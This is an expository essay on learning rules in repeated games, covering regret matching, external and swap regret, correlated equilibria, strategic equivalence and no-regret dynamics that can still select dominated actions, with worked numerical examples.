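# What makes a learning rule in games "natural": no-regret, strategic equivalence and interpretability

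## Learning rules in repeated games and what "natural" has meant

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's outcome also depends on what the others do. Players may be people, firms, countries, computer programs or genes. A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite list of actions, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each combination of actions. Much of the theory concerns equilibrium, a state that no player has a reason to leave. The theory of learning in games is about what happens before equilibrium, as players play the same game repeatedly and adjust their behaviour from experience.

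### Games, strategies and learning rules

The prisoner's dilemma is the most familiar example. Two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
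| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5 if the other player cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if the other player defects. Defection therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so game theorists call cooperation a strictly dominated action. Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

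Players can randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. Payoffs are then averages weighted by the probabilities. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperation earns 3q on average and defection earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. The pair (3q, 1 + 4q) is the player's payoff vector, which lists what each action would earn against the others' current strategies. At q = ½ it is (1.5, 3). The gain from defecting is the difference between the entries, 1 + q.

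A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the only equilibrium has both players choosing the three actions with equal probability. Each action then has an expected payoff of 0, so both players are indifferent among all three. This indifference makes it hard to explain how players could learn the equilibrium. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) ask what would move a player towards the exact probabilities that make the opponents indifferent, when the player does not know the opponents' payoffs.

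A learning rule says how a player's strategy changes in response to past play and payoffs. Theorists tend to call it a "dynamic" when time is continuous or when all the players' rules run together. Toonsi and Shamma write the simplest kind as ẋ = f(x, p), where x is the player's mixed strategy, p is the payoff vector and ẋ is the rate at which the strategy changes. For a player in the prisoner's dilemma, p is (3q, 1 + 4q), where q is the probability that the other player cooperates, which changes as that player learns. In a different game, f stays the same and only the source of p changes, so one can study how a single rule performs across many games.

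Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is an early learning rule for games played in discrete rounds. The player counts the opponent's past actions, treats the frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and chooses the best reply to it. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give the example of an opponent who has played rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper. The estimated mixture is 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors. Against it, rock earns −0.2 on average, scissors 0 and paper 0.2, so the player chooses paper. The procedure makes sense against an opponent whose mixture is fixed, but when both players use it, either player's mixture may change.

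### Why economists want a process behind equilibrium

Nash equilibrium describes players whose beliefs about one another's strategies are exactly right. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) ask how and when players might come to hold such beliefs, and give repeated play as one answer. Rationality alone is not enough. As Fudenberg and Levine (2009) explain in *Learning and Equilibrium*, players can all be rational, and all know that they are, and still expect different equilibria. In laboratory games, play is often much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first. In *Whither Game Theory*, Fudenberg and Levine (2016) add that equilibrium theory predicts poorly in "beauty contest" games, where players must estimate what everyone else will choose, if people have had too little time to learn. Both observations fit the view that equilibrium, where it appears,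 comes from experience.

If so, an equilibrium that no plausible process reaches is a doubtful prediction. Hart and Mas-Colell (2012), in *Simple Adaptive Strategies*, call the justification of such an equilibrium concept "shaky". The computer scientist Kamal Jain put it more bluntly, in a maxim quoted in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026): "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." Economists commonly answer that the players "will eventually get there", according to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026). But that answer is a claim about learning, and it is weak unless the players might follow the rule that gets them there.

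In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) advise against making convergence to equilibrium the main reason for interest in a learning rule. There should be some reason to think the rule approximates behaviour in a case of interest. Otherwise the argument is circular, because theorists select rules that reach equilibrium and then cite the rules' success as support for equilibrium. For a similar reason, Fudenberg and Levine reject the assumption that players' learning rules start out in equilibrium with one another, since it presupposes the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. Plausibility therefore needs its own standard, which many theorists have described with the word "natural".

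### "Natural" as simple and adaptive

Hart and Mas-Colell first apply "natural" to processes that "to some degree reflect observed patterns of behavior". They then narrow their focus to strategies that are simple, so that a player can use them easily, and adaptive, which connects them to how people actually behave. By the end of the essay, they use "natural" to mean only simple and adaptive, without requiring that the strategy be optimal.

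These rules of thumb move a player in directions that seem to improve payoffs. They fall between learning in which players hold explicit probabilistic beliefs about the game and their opponents and revise them during play, and biological evolution, in which selection and mutation change the make-up of a population and individuals need not reason at all. Hart, in *Adaptive Heuristics*, regards them as a bridge between rational and behavioural viewpoints.

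The leading example of a natural rule is regret matching, under which a player switches to other actions with probabilities proportional to how much better those actions would have done in the past. Hart and Mas-Colell judge naturalness by a rule's steps rather than by the equilibrium it leads to, so they do not call some other rules natural even though these lead to the same kind of equilibrium. Those rules require players to compute an eigenvector (a vector that a given matrix only stretches or shrinks) in every period, which Hart and Mas-Colell consider neither simple nor easy to interpret as adaptive behaviour.

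The properties expected of a "natural" learning rule have changed over the years. In *Nash Equilibrium and Dynamics*, a talk for John Nash's eightieth birthday, Hart (2008) listed four: no exhaustive search, simplicity, efficiency in time and computation, and uncoupledness, which means that a player's rule doesn't use the other players' payoff functions. Slides for another talk by Hart (2008) include "adaptive" on the list, explained as "reacting" and "improving". The 2012 essay treats uncoupledness as part of simplicity. These differences matter mainly for rules that have only some of the properties, such as an exhaustive search that is uncoupled.

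Toonsi and Shamma say that the notion of a natural learning rule is "subject to interpretation", but that it usually means a rule that is simple and adaptive. Their examples are fictitious play, gradient play (in which the strategy moves in the direction of steepest payoff increase) and the replicator dynamic (in which actions with above-average payoffs gain probability). Biggar and colleagues use the word in a much stronger sense, applying it to one rule rather than a class. They propose to adopt the replicator dynamic as "the natural model of behavior".

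### Three criteria

Three properties are more definite than "natural" and could help decide whether a rule deserves the name. One is no-regret. A player's external regret is how much more the player would have earned in total by playing the single best fixed action throughout. Someone who cooperates for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a constant cooperator earns 30. Defecting would have earned 50, so the regret is 20, or 2 per round. A rule is no-regret if average regret falls to zero or below in the long run whatever the other players do. Fictitious play fails this test. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions, A and B, and nothing if they choose the same one. Each player initially thinks the other is more likely to play B, so both play A. After seeing this, each thinks the other is more likely to play A, so both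 switch to B, and they continue to alternate. They earn 0 forever, while a player who had always played A would have earned 1 every second round. Average regret is therefore ½, even though the frequencies of A and B approach those of the game's mixed equilibrium.

Another criterion is invariance under strategic equivalence: a rule should lead to the same behaviour in games with the same incentives. Suppose a sponsor pays each player in the prisoner's dilemma an extra 10 whenever the other player cooperates. The 3 becomes 13 and the 5 becomes 15, while the 0 and the 1 stay the same. Defecting still gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, because the player's own action does not affect whether they receive the bonus. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) separates payoffs into a strategic component, which varies with the player's own choice,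 and a non-strategic one, which does not. Changes in the non-strategic component do not affect the paper's learning rules. This is reasonable for a player who only wants to choose well, since nothing the player does in a round can alter that round's bonus. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a person who has just received 13 instead of 3 would be equally ready to switch.

A learning rule is interpretable if one can state the link from payoffs to strategy change as a simple behavioural rule, such as "Switch more often to what would have paid better". An instruction to play the entries of an eigenvector does not qualify, at least until someone explains what the eigenvector means to the player. Interpretability has no numerical measure, and judgements about it will differ. The difficult cases are higher-order rules, which have internal variables beyond the current strategy. Toonsi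 and Shamma note that these variables may represent forecasts, estimates or a dependence on the path of past play, all of which have a behavioural reading. They also accept that adding variables affects how one interprets the rule, and they look for restrictions on what a theorist may add.

### Three questions in one word

Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers studying multi-agent learning had different aims and often did not state them. They identified five: computing equilibria, describing how people or other agents learn, finding which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, designing controllers that cooperate, and advising a single agent on how to get a high reward. The word "natural" is similarly ambiguous. A theorist who calls a learning rule natural may mean that it describes what players do, that it is sensible for a player to follow, or that a player could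 carry it out.

Fudenberg and Levine place description and prediction first among economists' aims, and testing whether a rule describes behaviour requires data. But many plausible rules produce similar behaviour in simple settings, and Fudenberg and Levine cite an argument by the economist T. C. Salmon that the prevailing tests are too weak to tell them apart. Theorists have therefore relied on an indirect argument. People have developed their ways of learning over a long time, so it is a reasonable guess, though only a guess, that a rule that would be good advice also describes their behaviour fairly well.

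Which learning rules are sensible depends on whether the same players meet repeatedly. If a large population is rematched at random in every round, a player's choice today has almost no effect on tomorrow's opponent, so considering only current payoffs is close to optimal. Two players who meet in every round can teach each other. Shoham and colleagues give a game in which the row player earns 2 from Down and 1 from Up if the column player chooses Left, and 4 from Down and 3 from Up if the column player chooses Right. Down earns 1 more than Up whatever the column player chooses, but the column player's best reply is Left to Down and Right to Up. A row player who always picks Down ends up with 2 per round, while one who persists with Up until the column player adapts ends up with 3. The second player earns more but has a regret of 1 in every round, because the calculation of regret holds the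 column player's actions fixed. Shoham and colleagues raise the same objection to no-regret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it leads to permanent defection and rules out tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action. Fudenberg and Levine set a more modest standard, that a rule should have no fairly obvious and simple superior alternative.

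Whether a player could carry out a rule depends on information and computation. The payoff vector includes what the actions not taken would have earned, so a player who sees only the payoffs actually received cannot fill it in. Biggar and colleagues regard it as implicit in any "sensible" learning rule that a player can compute each step in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game's description. This does not limit the number of steps, so a rule could meet the condition and still take exponentially long to converge. The condition is also much weaker than requiring that a person find the rule easy. Standard algorithms approximate eigenvectors in polynomial time, but Hart and Mas-Colell thought eigenvectors too complicated for a natural rule.

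## Regret matching: a no-regret rule that people could follow

Regret matching is Hart and Mas-Colell's leading example of a natural rule. Whether it is also a no-regret rule depends on which version the player uses and how the opponents behave.

### External and swap regret

Suppose a player has played T rounds. Let aₜ be the player's action in round t, bₜ the actions of the other players, and u(a, b) the player's payoff from action a when the others choose b. With k standing for a fixed action, average external regret is:

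external regret = max over k of (1/T) Σₜ [u(k, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. Let φ be a list of substitutes, such as "rock instead of paper, and otherwise no change". Average swap regret is the gain from the best such list:

swap regret = max over φ of (1/T) Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Since φ could replace every action with the same k, swap regret is never smaller than external regret, but it can be much larger. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 for each player. If play alternates between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, each player wins half the rounds and loses half, averaging 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, always playing scissors −2.5, and always playing paper −3.5,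 so external regret is 0. But if a player had played rock whenever they played paper, each loss would have been a win. That would have raised their payoff by 2 in half the rounds, so average swap regret is 1.

The no-regret guarantee goes back to James Hannan, who proved in 1957 that a player can achieve it with probability one. Game theorists also call a no-regret rule "Hannan-consistent". Such a rule has to randomize. If a player's choices are predictable, an opponent or an unlucky environment can give the chosen action a payoff of 0 in every round and every other action a payoff of 1. The player then earns nothing, but there is at least one action that the player chose in no more than half the rounds, and always playing it would have earned at least ½ per round on average. Hartline gives this argument for every deterministic rule, so the failure of fictitious play is not peculiar to the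 game with actions A and B.

### One round of regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published in 2000, set out the rule. In each round, the player goes through four steps:

1. Take the action j from the last round and the average payoff U over all rounds so far.
2. For each other action k, work out V(k), the average payoff the player would have had if k had replaced j every time the player chose j, with everything else unchanged.
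3. Let the regret R(j, k) be V(k) − U if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.
4. Switch to each k with probability c × R(j, k), and otherwise play j again.

The constant c must be small enough that the switching probabilities always add up to less than 1. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, any c below 1 works.

Suppose a player has two actions, A and B, and c = 0.5. After ten rounds, the last of which was an A, the player's average payoff is 0.4. It would have been 0.7 if the player had chosen B every time they chose A. The regret is 0.3, so the player switches to B with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and otherwise repeats A. If the player repeats A and earns 0 when B would have earned 1, the total gain from replacing A with B rises from 10 × 0.3 = 3 to 4. The regret is then 4/11, or about 0.36, and the probability of switching rises to about 0.18. If the player had switched to B instead,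 the next decision would have depended on the regret for having played B rather than A.

The player does not form beliefs about the opponents or look for a best reply. The player may switch to any action that would have done better, but favors the current action simply because it is the current one. Hart and Mas-Colell compare having zero regret to the saying "never change a winning team", and the advantage of the current action to the "status quo bias" that psychologists have found in people's decisions. They also note that the rule resembles models that economists have fitted to laboratory play, especially those of Ido Erev and Alvin Roth. These parallels make it a reasonable hypothesis that people follow the rule, but they do not test whether people do.

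The tendency to repeat an action also matters mathematically. Consider two players who want to choose the same one of two actions but start with different ones. If both always switched when the other action had positive regret, they would switch at the same time and never match. Regret matching leaves some chance of repeating the current action, so eventually one player switches while the other stays, and they coordinate.

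Regret matching also passes the test of strategic equivalence. A bonus that depends only on what the other players do adds the same amount to U and to V(k), so the regrets do not change. But doubling all payoffs doubles the regrets, which doubles the probability of switching unless the player also halves c.

### From vanishing regret to correlated equilibrium

The main theorem of the 2000 paper is that if all players use regret matching, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The record is the list of frequencies with which each combination of actions has occurred.

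A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over the players' actions that can be explained with a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from it and privately tells each player their own part. No player who hears their recommendation expects to gain by doing something else. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player expects to gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation, instead of agreeing to follow it.

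Both concepts are statements about regret, as Hartline shows by letting the mediator use the record itself. The mediator picks one of the T past rounds at random and tells each player what they did in that round. Consider a player who plays k whenever the mediator recommends j, and otherwise obeys. The expected gain is

D(j, k) = (1/T) Σ [u(k, bₜ) − u(j, bₜ)], summed over the rounds in which aₜ = j.

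This is also what the player would have gained by replacing past plays of j with k, and its positive part is the regret R(j, k). The record is a correlated equilibrium exactly when D(j, k) is zero or negative for every player and every pair of actions, meaning that no player has swap regret. A player who committed to k in advance would gain the sum of D(j, k) over all j, and the largest such sum over all k is the external regret. The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive external regret.

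The alternation between scissors and paper is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other player has scissors and would rather play rock. Coarse correlated equilibria can even assign positive probability to strictly dominated actions. The two kinds of equilibrium are the same when every player has at most two actions. A Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of either kind in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

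The theorem is about how often each combination of moves is played over time, not what the players do on a given day. In Hartline's variant of rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the players start with rock against scissors and take turns switching to the best reply. The column player moves to paper, the row player to scissors, the column player to rock, and so on, until they have played all six combinations that aren't ties and the cycle repeats. In the long run, each combination is played a sixth of the time. These frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper thinks the opponent is equally likely to play rock or scissors, and so expects 0 from obeying, −2.5 from rock and −3.5 from scissors. Yet play never settles down, and anyone who noticed the cycle could predict the next move.

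With regret matching, even the record of play need not settle on one distribution. According to the 2000 paper, it either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, or leaves the set of correlated equilibria again and again while getting ever closer to it. This is because if the record stayed inside the set, all regrets would be zero and the players would repeat their actions forever. Hart and Mas-Colell write that regret-matchers and fully rational players become "essentially indistinguishable", but they are referring to long-run statistics, and the order of moves could still distinguish the two.

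The players' actions can be correlated in the record of play without a mediator, even though the players randomize separately in every round. This is because all players see the same history and their regrets depend on it.

### The proof through approachability

Hart and Mas-Colell first prove that regrets vanish under a different rule, using a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. Blackwell studied repeated decisions whose payoffs are vectors, and asked when a player can force the average vector towards a given set. Here the vector lists D(j, k) for every pair of actions, and the target set is the region where no entry is positive. The player can force the average towards this region if, whenever the average is outside it, some mixed strategy keeps the expected new vector from pointing further away, whatever the other players do.

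For regrets, a suitable mixed strategy x satisfies one equation for each action j:

Σₖ x(k) R(k, j) = x(j) Σₖ R(j, k)

If R(j, k) is the rate at which probability flows from j to k, the equation means that as much probability flows into each action as out of it. Such a vector x is called an invariant or stationary distribution, and it is an eigenvector of the matrix of switching probabilities.

Suppose R(A, B) = 0.3 and R(B, A) = 0.1, which can happen if the player has often chosen each action at the wrong time. The equation gives x(A) = ¼ and x(B) = ¾. Let d be B's payoff minus A's payoff in the next round. On average, the round adds d/4 to the total gain from replacing A with B, and −3d/4 to the total gain from replacing B with A. Weighting these amounts by the current regrets and adding them gives 0.3 × d/4 − 0.1 × 3d/4 = 0. Because the sum is zero for every d, the vector of expected additions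 is at right angles to the vector of current regrets, whatever the opponents do.

By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of length at most L, at right angles on average, increases the squared distance between the total regret vector and the target by at most L² on average. After T rounds the squared distance is at most about TL², so the distance is at most about L√T. Average regret is the total divided by T, so its bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

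In regret matching, the player uses the regrets as probabilities of switching from the last action instead of solving the equation, so the proof is longer. Late in the game, one more round hardly changes the averages, so the switching probabilities stay nearly the same for many rounds. Over such a stretch, repeated switching gradually brings the frequencies of the player's actions close to the balance that the eigenvector gives at once. The chance of repeating an action prevents the player from jumping back and forth in step with the opponents.

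Some rules converge faster if all players use them. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) presents a rule whose record after T rounds is within a multiple of log T / T of a correlated equilibrium. Players don't need to know the size of the payoffs in advance, as they do to choose c in regret matching. After 10,000 rounds, 1/√T is 0.01 and log T / T is about 0.0009, before multiplying by constants that depend on the game. But no rule can guarantee that regret shrinks faster than 1/√T against every opponent. Even when opponents play a fixed mixed strategy, chance fluctuations in their actions cause regrets of that size.

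### Opponents who see through the rule

The result for regret matching holds when every player uses it. Strictly, a no-regret rule must work whatever the other players do, and regret matching does not.

Suppose a player uses regret matching in a game with two actions, earning 1 for matching the opponent's action and 0 otherwise. The opponent always chooses the action that the player did not choose in the last round, so the player earns 1 only by switching actions. If the regrets fell to zero, the player would almost stop switching and earn close to 0 per round. But the opponent chooses one of the two actions at least half the time, so always playing that action would have earned at least ½ per round. The regrets therefore cannot fall to zero.

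Hart and Mas-Colell accept this limitation because such opponents are too sophisticated for a study of simple adaptive behaviour. Cahn (2004), in *General Procedures Leading to Correlated Equilibria*, showed that a single regret-matcher's regrets still vanish if the effect of changing one of that player's actions on the others' later play shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Other regret-matchers meet this condition because any one round counts for less in their averages as more rounds are played. The opponent in the matching game does not, since they react as strongly to the player's previous action in round one million as in round two.

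A player who wants a guarantee against any opponents can use an even simpler rule, *unconditional* regret matching. It ignores the last action and chooses among the actions with positive external regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. With regrets of 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and none for A, the player chooses B with probability ¾ and C with probability ¼. The rule satisfies Blackwell's condition without requiring an eigenvector. The player's expected payoff is ¾ of B's payoff plus ¼ of C's, so the two actions' differences from this average, weighted by ¾ and ¼, again sum to zero. The result is weaker, because only external regret is sure to vanish.

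| Rule | How the player chooses | Regret that vanishes against any opponents | Where the record goes if everyone uses the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | Switches from the last action in proportion to regret | None guaranteed | Correlated equilibria |
| Unconditional regret matching | Picks actions in proportion to external regret | External | Coarse correlated equilibria |
| Eigenvector version | Solves the balance equation every round | Swap (and so external) | Correlated equilibria |

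### Is an eigenvector uninterpretable?

Two older rules also lead to correlated equilibrium. In calibrated learning, which Foster and Vohra introduced in 1997, each player forecasts the others' play and chooses a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, so when a player gives an action a 30% chance, the others take it about 30% of the time. The second rule, Fudenberg and Levine's conditional smooth fictitious play from 1999, builds on smooth fictitious play, in which a player usually chooses the best reply to the past frequencies of the others' actions but sometimes chooses another action. In the conditional version, the player keeps a separate record of those frequencies for each of their own actions.

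Hart and Mas-Colell do not call these two rules natural, because both require finding an eigenvector of a matrix in every round. In Foster and Vohra's procedure, that matrix also grows over time. The 2000 paper's test of whether a rule is simple is to "try to explain it verbally". Hart and Mas-Colell also reject their own eigenvector version by this standard, which is why they took on the longer proof.

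Their objection is that the eigenvector is hard to compute and has no behavioural meaning. How hard it is to compute depends on the number of actions. With two actions, one division is enough, because the ratio of x(A) to x(B) equals the ratio of R(B, A) to R(A, B). With ten actions, the player has to solve a system of linear equations, which is easy for a computer but tedious by hand. Regret matching with ten actions is not easy for a person either, because it requires a running average for each of the 90 ordered pairs of actions, and each update requires knowing what the other nine actions would have earned. Unconditional regret matching needs only ten averages, one for each action.

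One can interpret the eigenvector by imagining a player who reconsiders before acting. The player is inclined to switch from A to B, but if they were playing B they would have some reason to switch to C, and from C perhaps back to A. The eigenvector gives the probabilities of playing each action that further reconsideration would leave unchanged. Hartline presents another interpretation, based on a construction by Blum and Mansour. The player has one adviser for each action, and each adviser recommends a mixed strategy. The player chooses how often to listen to each adviser so that, for every action, the probability of consulting its adviser equals the probability of playing it.

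So it is too strong to object that the eigenvector is meaningless. But both explanations describe a calculation that the player completes before acting, and it is hard to believe that people do this in every round. Switching more readily to what would have done better is a reaction that one can recognize in people who have never heard of regret matching. This is a good reason to prefer regret matching as a model of people, but a much weaker reason to prefer it for a software agent, which can solve the equations almost instantly and may well face opponents who try to exploit it.

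### How much of the rule is essential

The result does not require the probability of switching to be exactly proportional to regret, which would be unrealistic to expect of people. The player can switch to k with probability g(R(j, k)), where g is continuous, zero at zero regret, and positive for positive regret. With squared regrets and c = 0.5, a regret of 0.3 leads to a switch with probability 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 instead of 0.15. Cahn proves that the record still approaches the correlated equilibria if everyone uses rules of this kind, and extends the result about unsophisticated opponents to these rules.

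The condition on jumps rules out some very simple behaviour. Raising regrets to a higher power makes the player concentrate more on the action with the largest regret. Any finite power keeps the no-regret guarantee, but in the limit the player always picks the action with the largest regret, which is a form of fictitious play, and the guarantee is lost. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, show that a player who instead picks at random among all actions with positive external regret, however small, can also be left with regret forever, even in a simple game where the aim is to choose the same action as someone else. Both rules are interpretable, and easier to put into words than regret matching, but they react too abruptly to be no-regret.

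The convergence theorem doesn't require the function g to be increasing. It would still hold if a player became more likely to switch as regret rose to 0.2, and less likely after that. This rule is easy to compute, but it is hard to think of a reason why anyone would behave that way. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that people switch more readily when they regret more. That hypothesis may be true, but only data on behaviour can support it.

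In the 1999 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that a rule based only on current regrets must take account of the player's own average payoff to be no-regret in every game. Fictitious play ignores this payoff. Smooth fictitious play does too and, with a fixed amount of smoothing, guarantees only that regret becomes small. A player using regret matching compares the alternatives with what the player has earned so far, and stops looking once no alternative beats it.

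### Players who see only their own payoffs

All these rules assume that players know what the actions they didn't take would have earned, but people often know only what they received. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell adapt regret matching to a player who does not know the payoff function, the other players' actions, or even how many other players there are.

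The player estimates what k would have earned in the rounds when they played j by using the rounds when they played k. Suppose the player chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If they play B and earn 0.7, they multiply the payoff by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and enter 2.8 as evidence of what B would have earned in place of A. On average the entry is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times B's payoff, which is what the player would expect from playing B whenever they would have played A. The player must also experiment a little with every action, since untried actions provide no evidence. With these changes, any distribution that the record of play keeps returning to in the long run is a correlated equilibrium.

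Learning takes longer when players see only the payoffs of the actions they choose. Hartline bounds the average regret of a related family of no-regret rules, which weight actions exponentially by their past payoffs. If h is the largest possible payoff and n is the number of rounds, the bound is 2h√(ln k / n) when the player sees the payoffs of all k actions and 2.63h√(k ln k / n) when the player sees only the payoff of the chosen action. With ten actions, the second bound takes about 17 times as many rounds to fall to the same level.

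The rule also becomes harder to interpret. "Do more of what has worked well" is easy to understand, but the player also has to know their own choice probabilities in each past round and divide by them. Leaving out this correction would bias the estimates against actions that the player seldom chooses.

Finally, for a player who sees only their own payoffs, strategic equivalence holds only on average. Suppose a sponsor adds 10 to the player's payoff in every round, regardless of what anyone plays. In the example, the bonus adds 40 to the estimated gain from replacing A with B each time the player plays B, and subtracts 10 each time they play A. The expected effect is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, but a few B's in quick succession can make B look far better than A, and the player may switch because of the bonus. A player who sees all the payoffs can subtract the bonus exactly.

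## No-regret players who choose dominated strategies or can be exploited

A player with no external regret has done at least as well as any fixed action would have. A player can meet this standard while choosing a strictly dominated action in every round, or while an opponent profits by steering their choices.

### Rotating through dominated twins

Suppose two players choose among actions A, B and C. Each earns 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Now give each action a twin: A′, B′ and C′. A twin counts as its original for the purpose of matching, but always pays its user 0.1 less. The payoffs from A and its twin are:

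| Own action | Other plays A or A′ | Other plays B or B′ | Other plays C or C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The players cycle through the twins together, both playing A′, then B′, then C′, and each earns 0.9 in every round. A player who had always played just one of A, B or C would have matched only every third round and averaged 1/3. External regret is therefore 1/3 − 0.9, or about −0.57, so neither player has positive regret, even though every action they play is strictly dominated.

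External regret does not detect the mistake because it compares actual play only with fixed actions. A player who had stuck to one action would have gained 0.1 per round but lost most of the matches, whose value offsets that gain. Swap regret compares actual play with the same rotation after each twin is replaced by its original, which gains 0.1 in every round. Average swap regret is therefore 0.1. If the players used twins in only some rounds, swap regret would be at least 0.1 times the fraction of those rounds, so a player whose average swap regret is 0.01 used twins in at most 10% of rounds.

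Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) gives a smaller example of the same kind, with two actions and their twins. The players choose each pair of matching twins with probability ½. A fixed action would earn ½, so the players have no regret as long as the penalty for using a twin is at most ½. With three pairs, the penalty could be as high as 2/3, and the players would then lose two thirds of what they could earn. Such examples require the players to have some common interest. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player has regret, the frequencies of their actions form a Nash equilibrium, which excludes strictly dominated actions.

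A learning rule that produces the rotation is easy to construct. A player follows the script A′, B′, C′ and keeps a running total of regret for each fixed action. If any total exceeds 1, the player permanently switches to unconditional regret matching. The script can leave a total regret of at most about 2, which becomes negligible when averaged over many rounds, and regret matching makes the average regret from later rounds vanish too. The rule is therefore no-regret against every opponent. When two players with the same script meet, neither ever abandons it.

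Piliouras and colleagues prove that this can happen even in much more structured games, including congestion games, where players choose among resources whose payoffs fall as more players use them. They construct no-regret rules that use only a player's own past payoffs. Under these rules, every player chooses a strictly dominated action in every period, while average regret falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of periods. Fast convergence therefore doesn't show that players are choosing sensibly. Strengthening external regret part of the way towards swap regret is not enough to rule out dominated actions either. They also show that proximal correlated equilibrium, a recent concept that rules out regret about a wider family of changes in strategy, can still give positive probability to such actions.

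These rules are contrived, and nobody proposes them as models of people, but they satisfy the no-regret criterion. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) explains that rationality in hindsight justifies a long stretch of play as a whole, but not what the players do at any particular time.

### No-regret rules that drop dominated actions

Under many familiar no-regret rules, a player would soon stop playing the twins. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk consider rules, such as unconditional regret matching, under which a player who has positive regret for some actions always plays one of them. Suppose the player's largest regret is less than a small number ε. An action with positive regret would have earned more than the player's actual average, and the best fixed action would have earned less than ε above that average. So every action the player might choose is within ε of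 the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies.

In the twin game, the regret for A′ is always 0.1 less than the regret for A. Once the largest regret is below 0.1, every twin has negative regret, so the player stops playing the twins. This argument requires both a guarantee that the largest regret falls and a player who plays only actions they regret not having played. The player with the script has the guarantee but doesn't choose actions this way, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

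Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this observation to show that the long-run frequencies under such rules behave like those of continuous-time fictitious play. So if both players use such rules, the frequency of strictly dominated actions goes to zero. In games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions, the frequencies approach the unique Nash equilibrium.

*The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) studies another large family of rules, called regularized learning. A player keeps a score for each action and, after every round, adds the action's latest payoff multiplied by a step size. The player then chooses the mixed strategy with the highest expected score minus a penalty, which keeps the strategy from jumping straight to the action with the highest score. One common penalty gives the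 exponential weights rule, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its score.

Suppose a player in the twin game uses this rule with a step size of 0.5, starting with equal scores. The score of A pulls ahead of the score of A′ by 0.05 per round, whatever the opponent does. After 100 rounds the difference is 5, and the player is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely to choose A as A′.

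Boone and Mertikopoulos asked which patterns of play survive such learning in general. They first tried a weak condition called resilience. A set of strategy profiles is resilient if, for every deviation by a player, the set contains some profile at which the deviation would not raise that player's payoff. They prove that the strategies of regularized learners always settle into a resilient set, though they may keep moving inside it. But the set of all profiles that use only twins is also resilient. For example, if both players were at C′, a player who deviated to A would get 0 instead of 0.9. Deviating to C would be better than staying at C′, but the set can still be resilient because the profile that makes a deviation unprofitable can be different for each deviation.

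They therefore turned to a stronger condition, closure under better replies. Take a list of actions for each player. The lists are closed under better replies if, whenever all players use only listed actions, possibly mixing them, any reply that gives a player at least their current payoff also uses only actions on that player's list. The three twins fail this condition because A is a better reply to A′ than A′ is. The single action A for each player meets it, since every other action has a lower payoff against A. In general, a single combination of actions is closed under better replies exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviated would get a lower payoff.

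Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that the set of strategies built from such lists is stable and attracting under regularized learning if and only if the lists are closed under better replies. "Stable and attracting" means that if players start close enough to the set, they very probably stay close and approach it in the long run. The result holds for many penalties, and even for players who see only the payoffs they receive. With exponential weights and a constant step size, the distance to the set shrinks geometrically.

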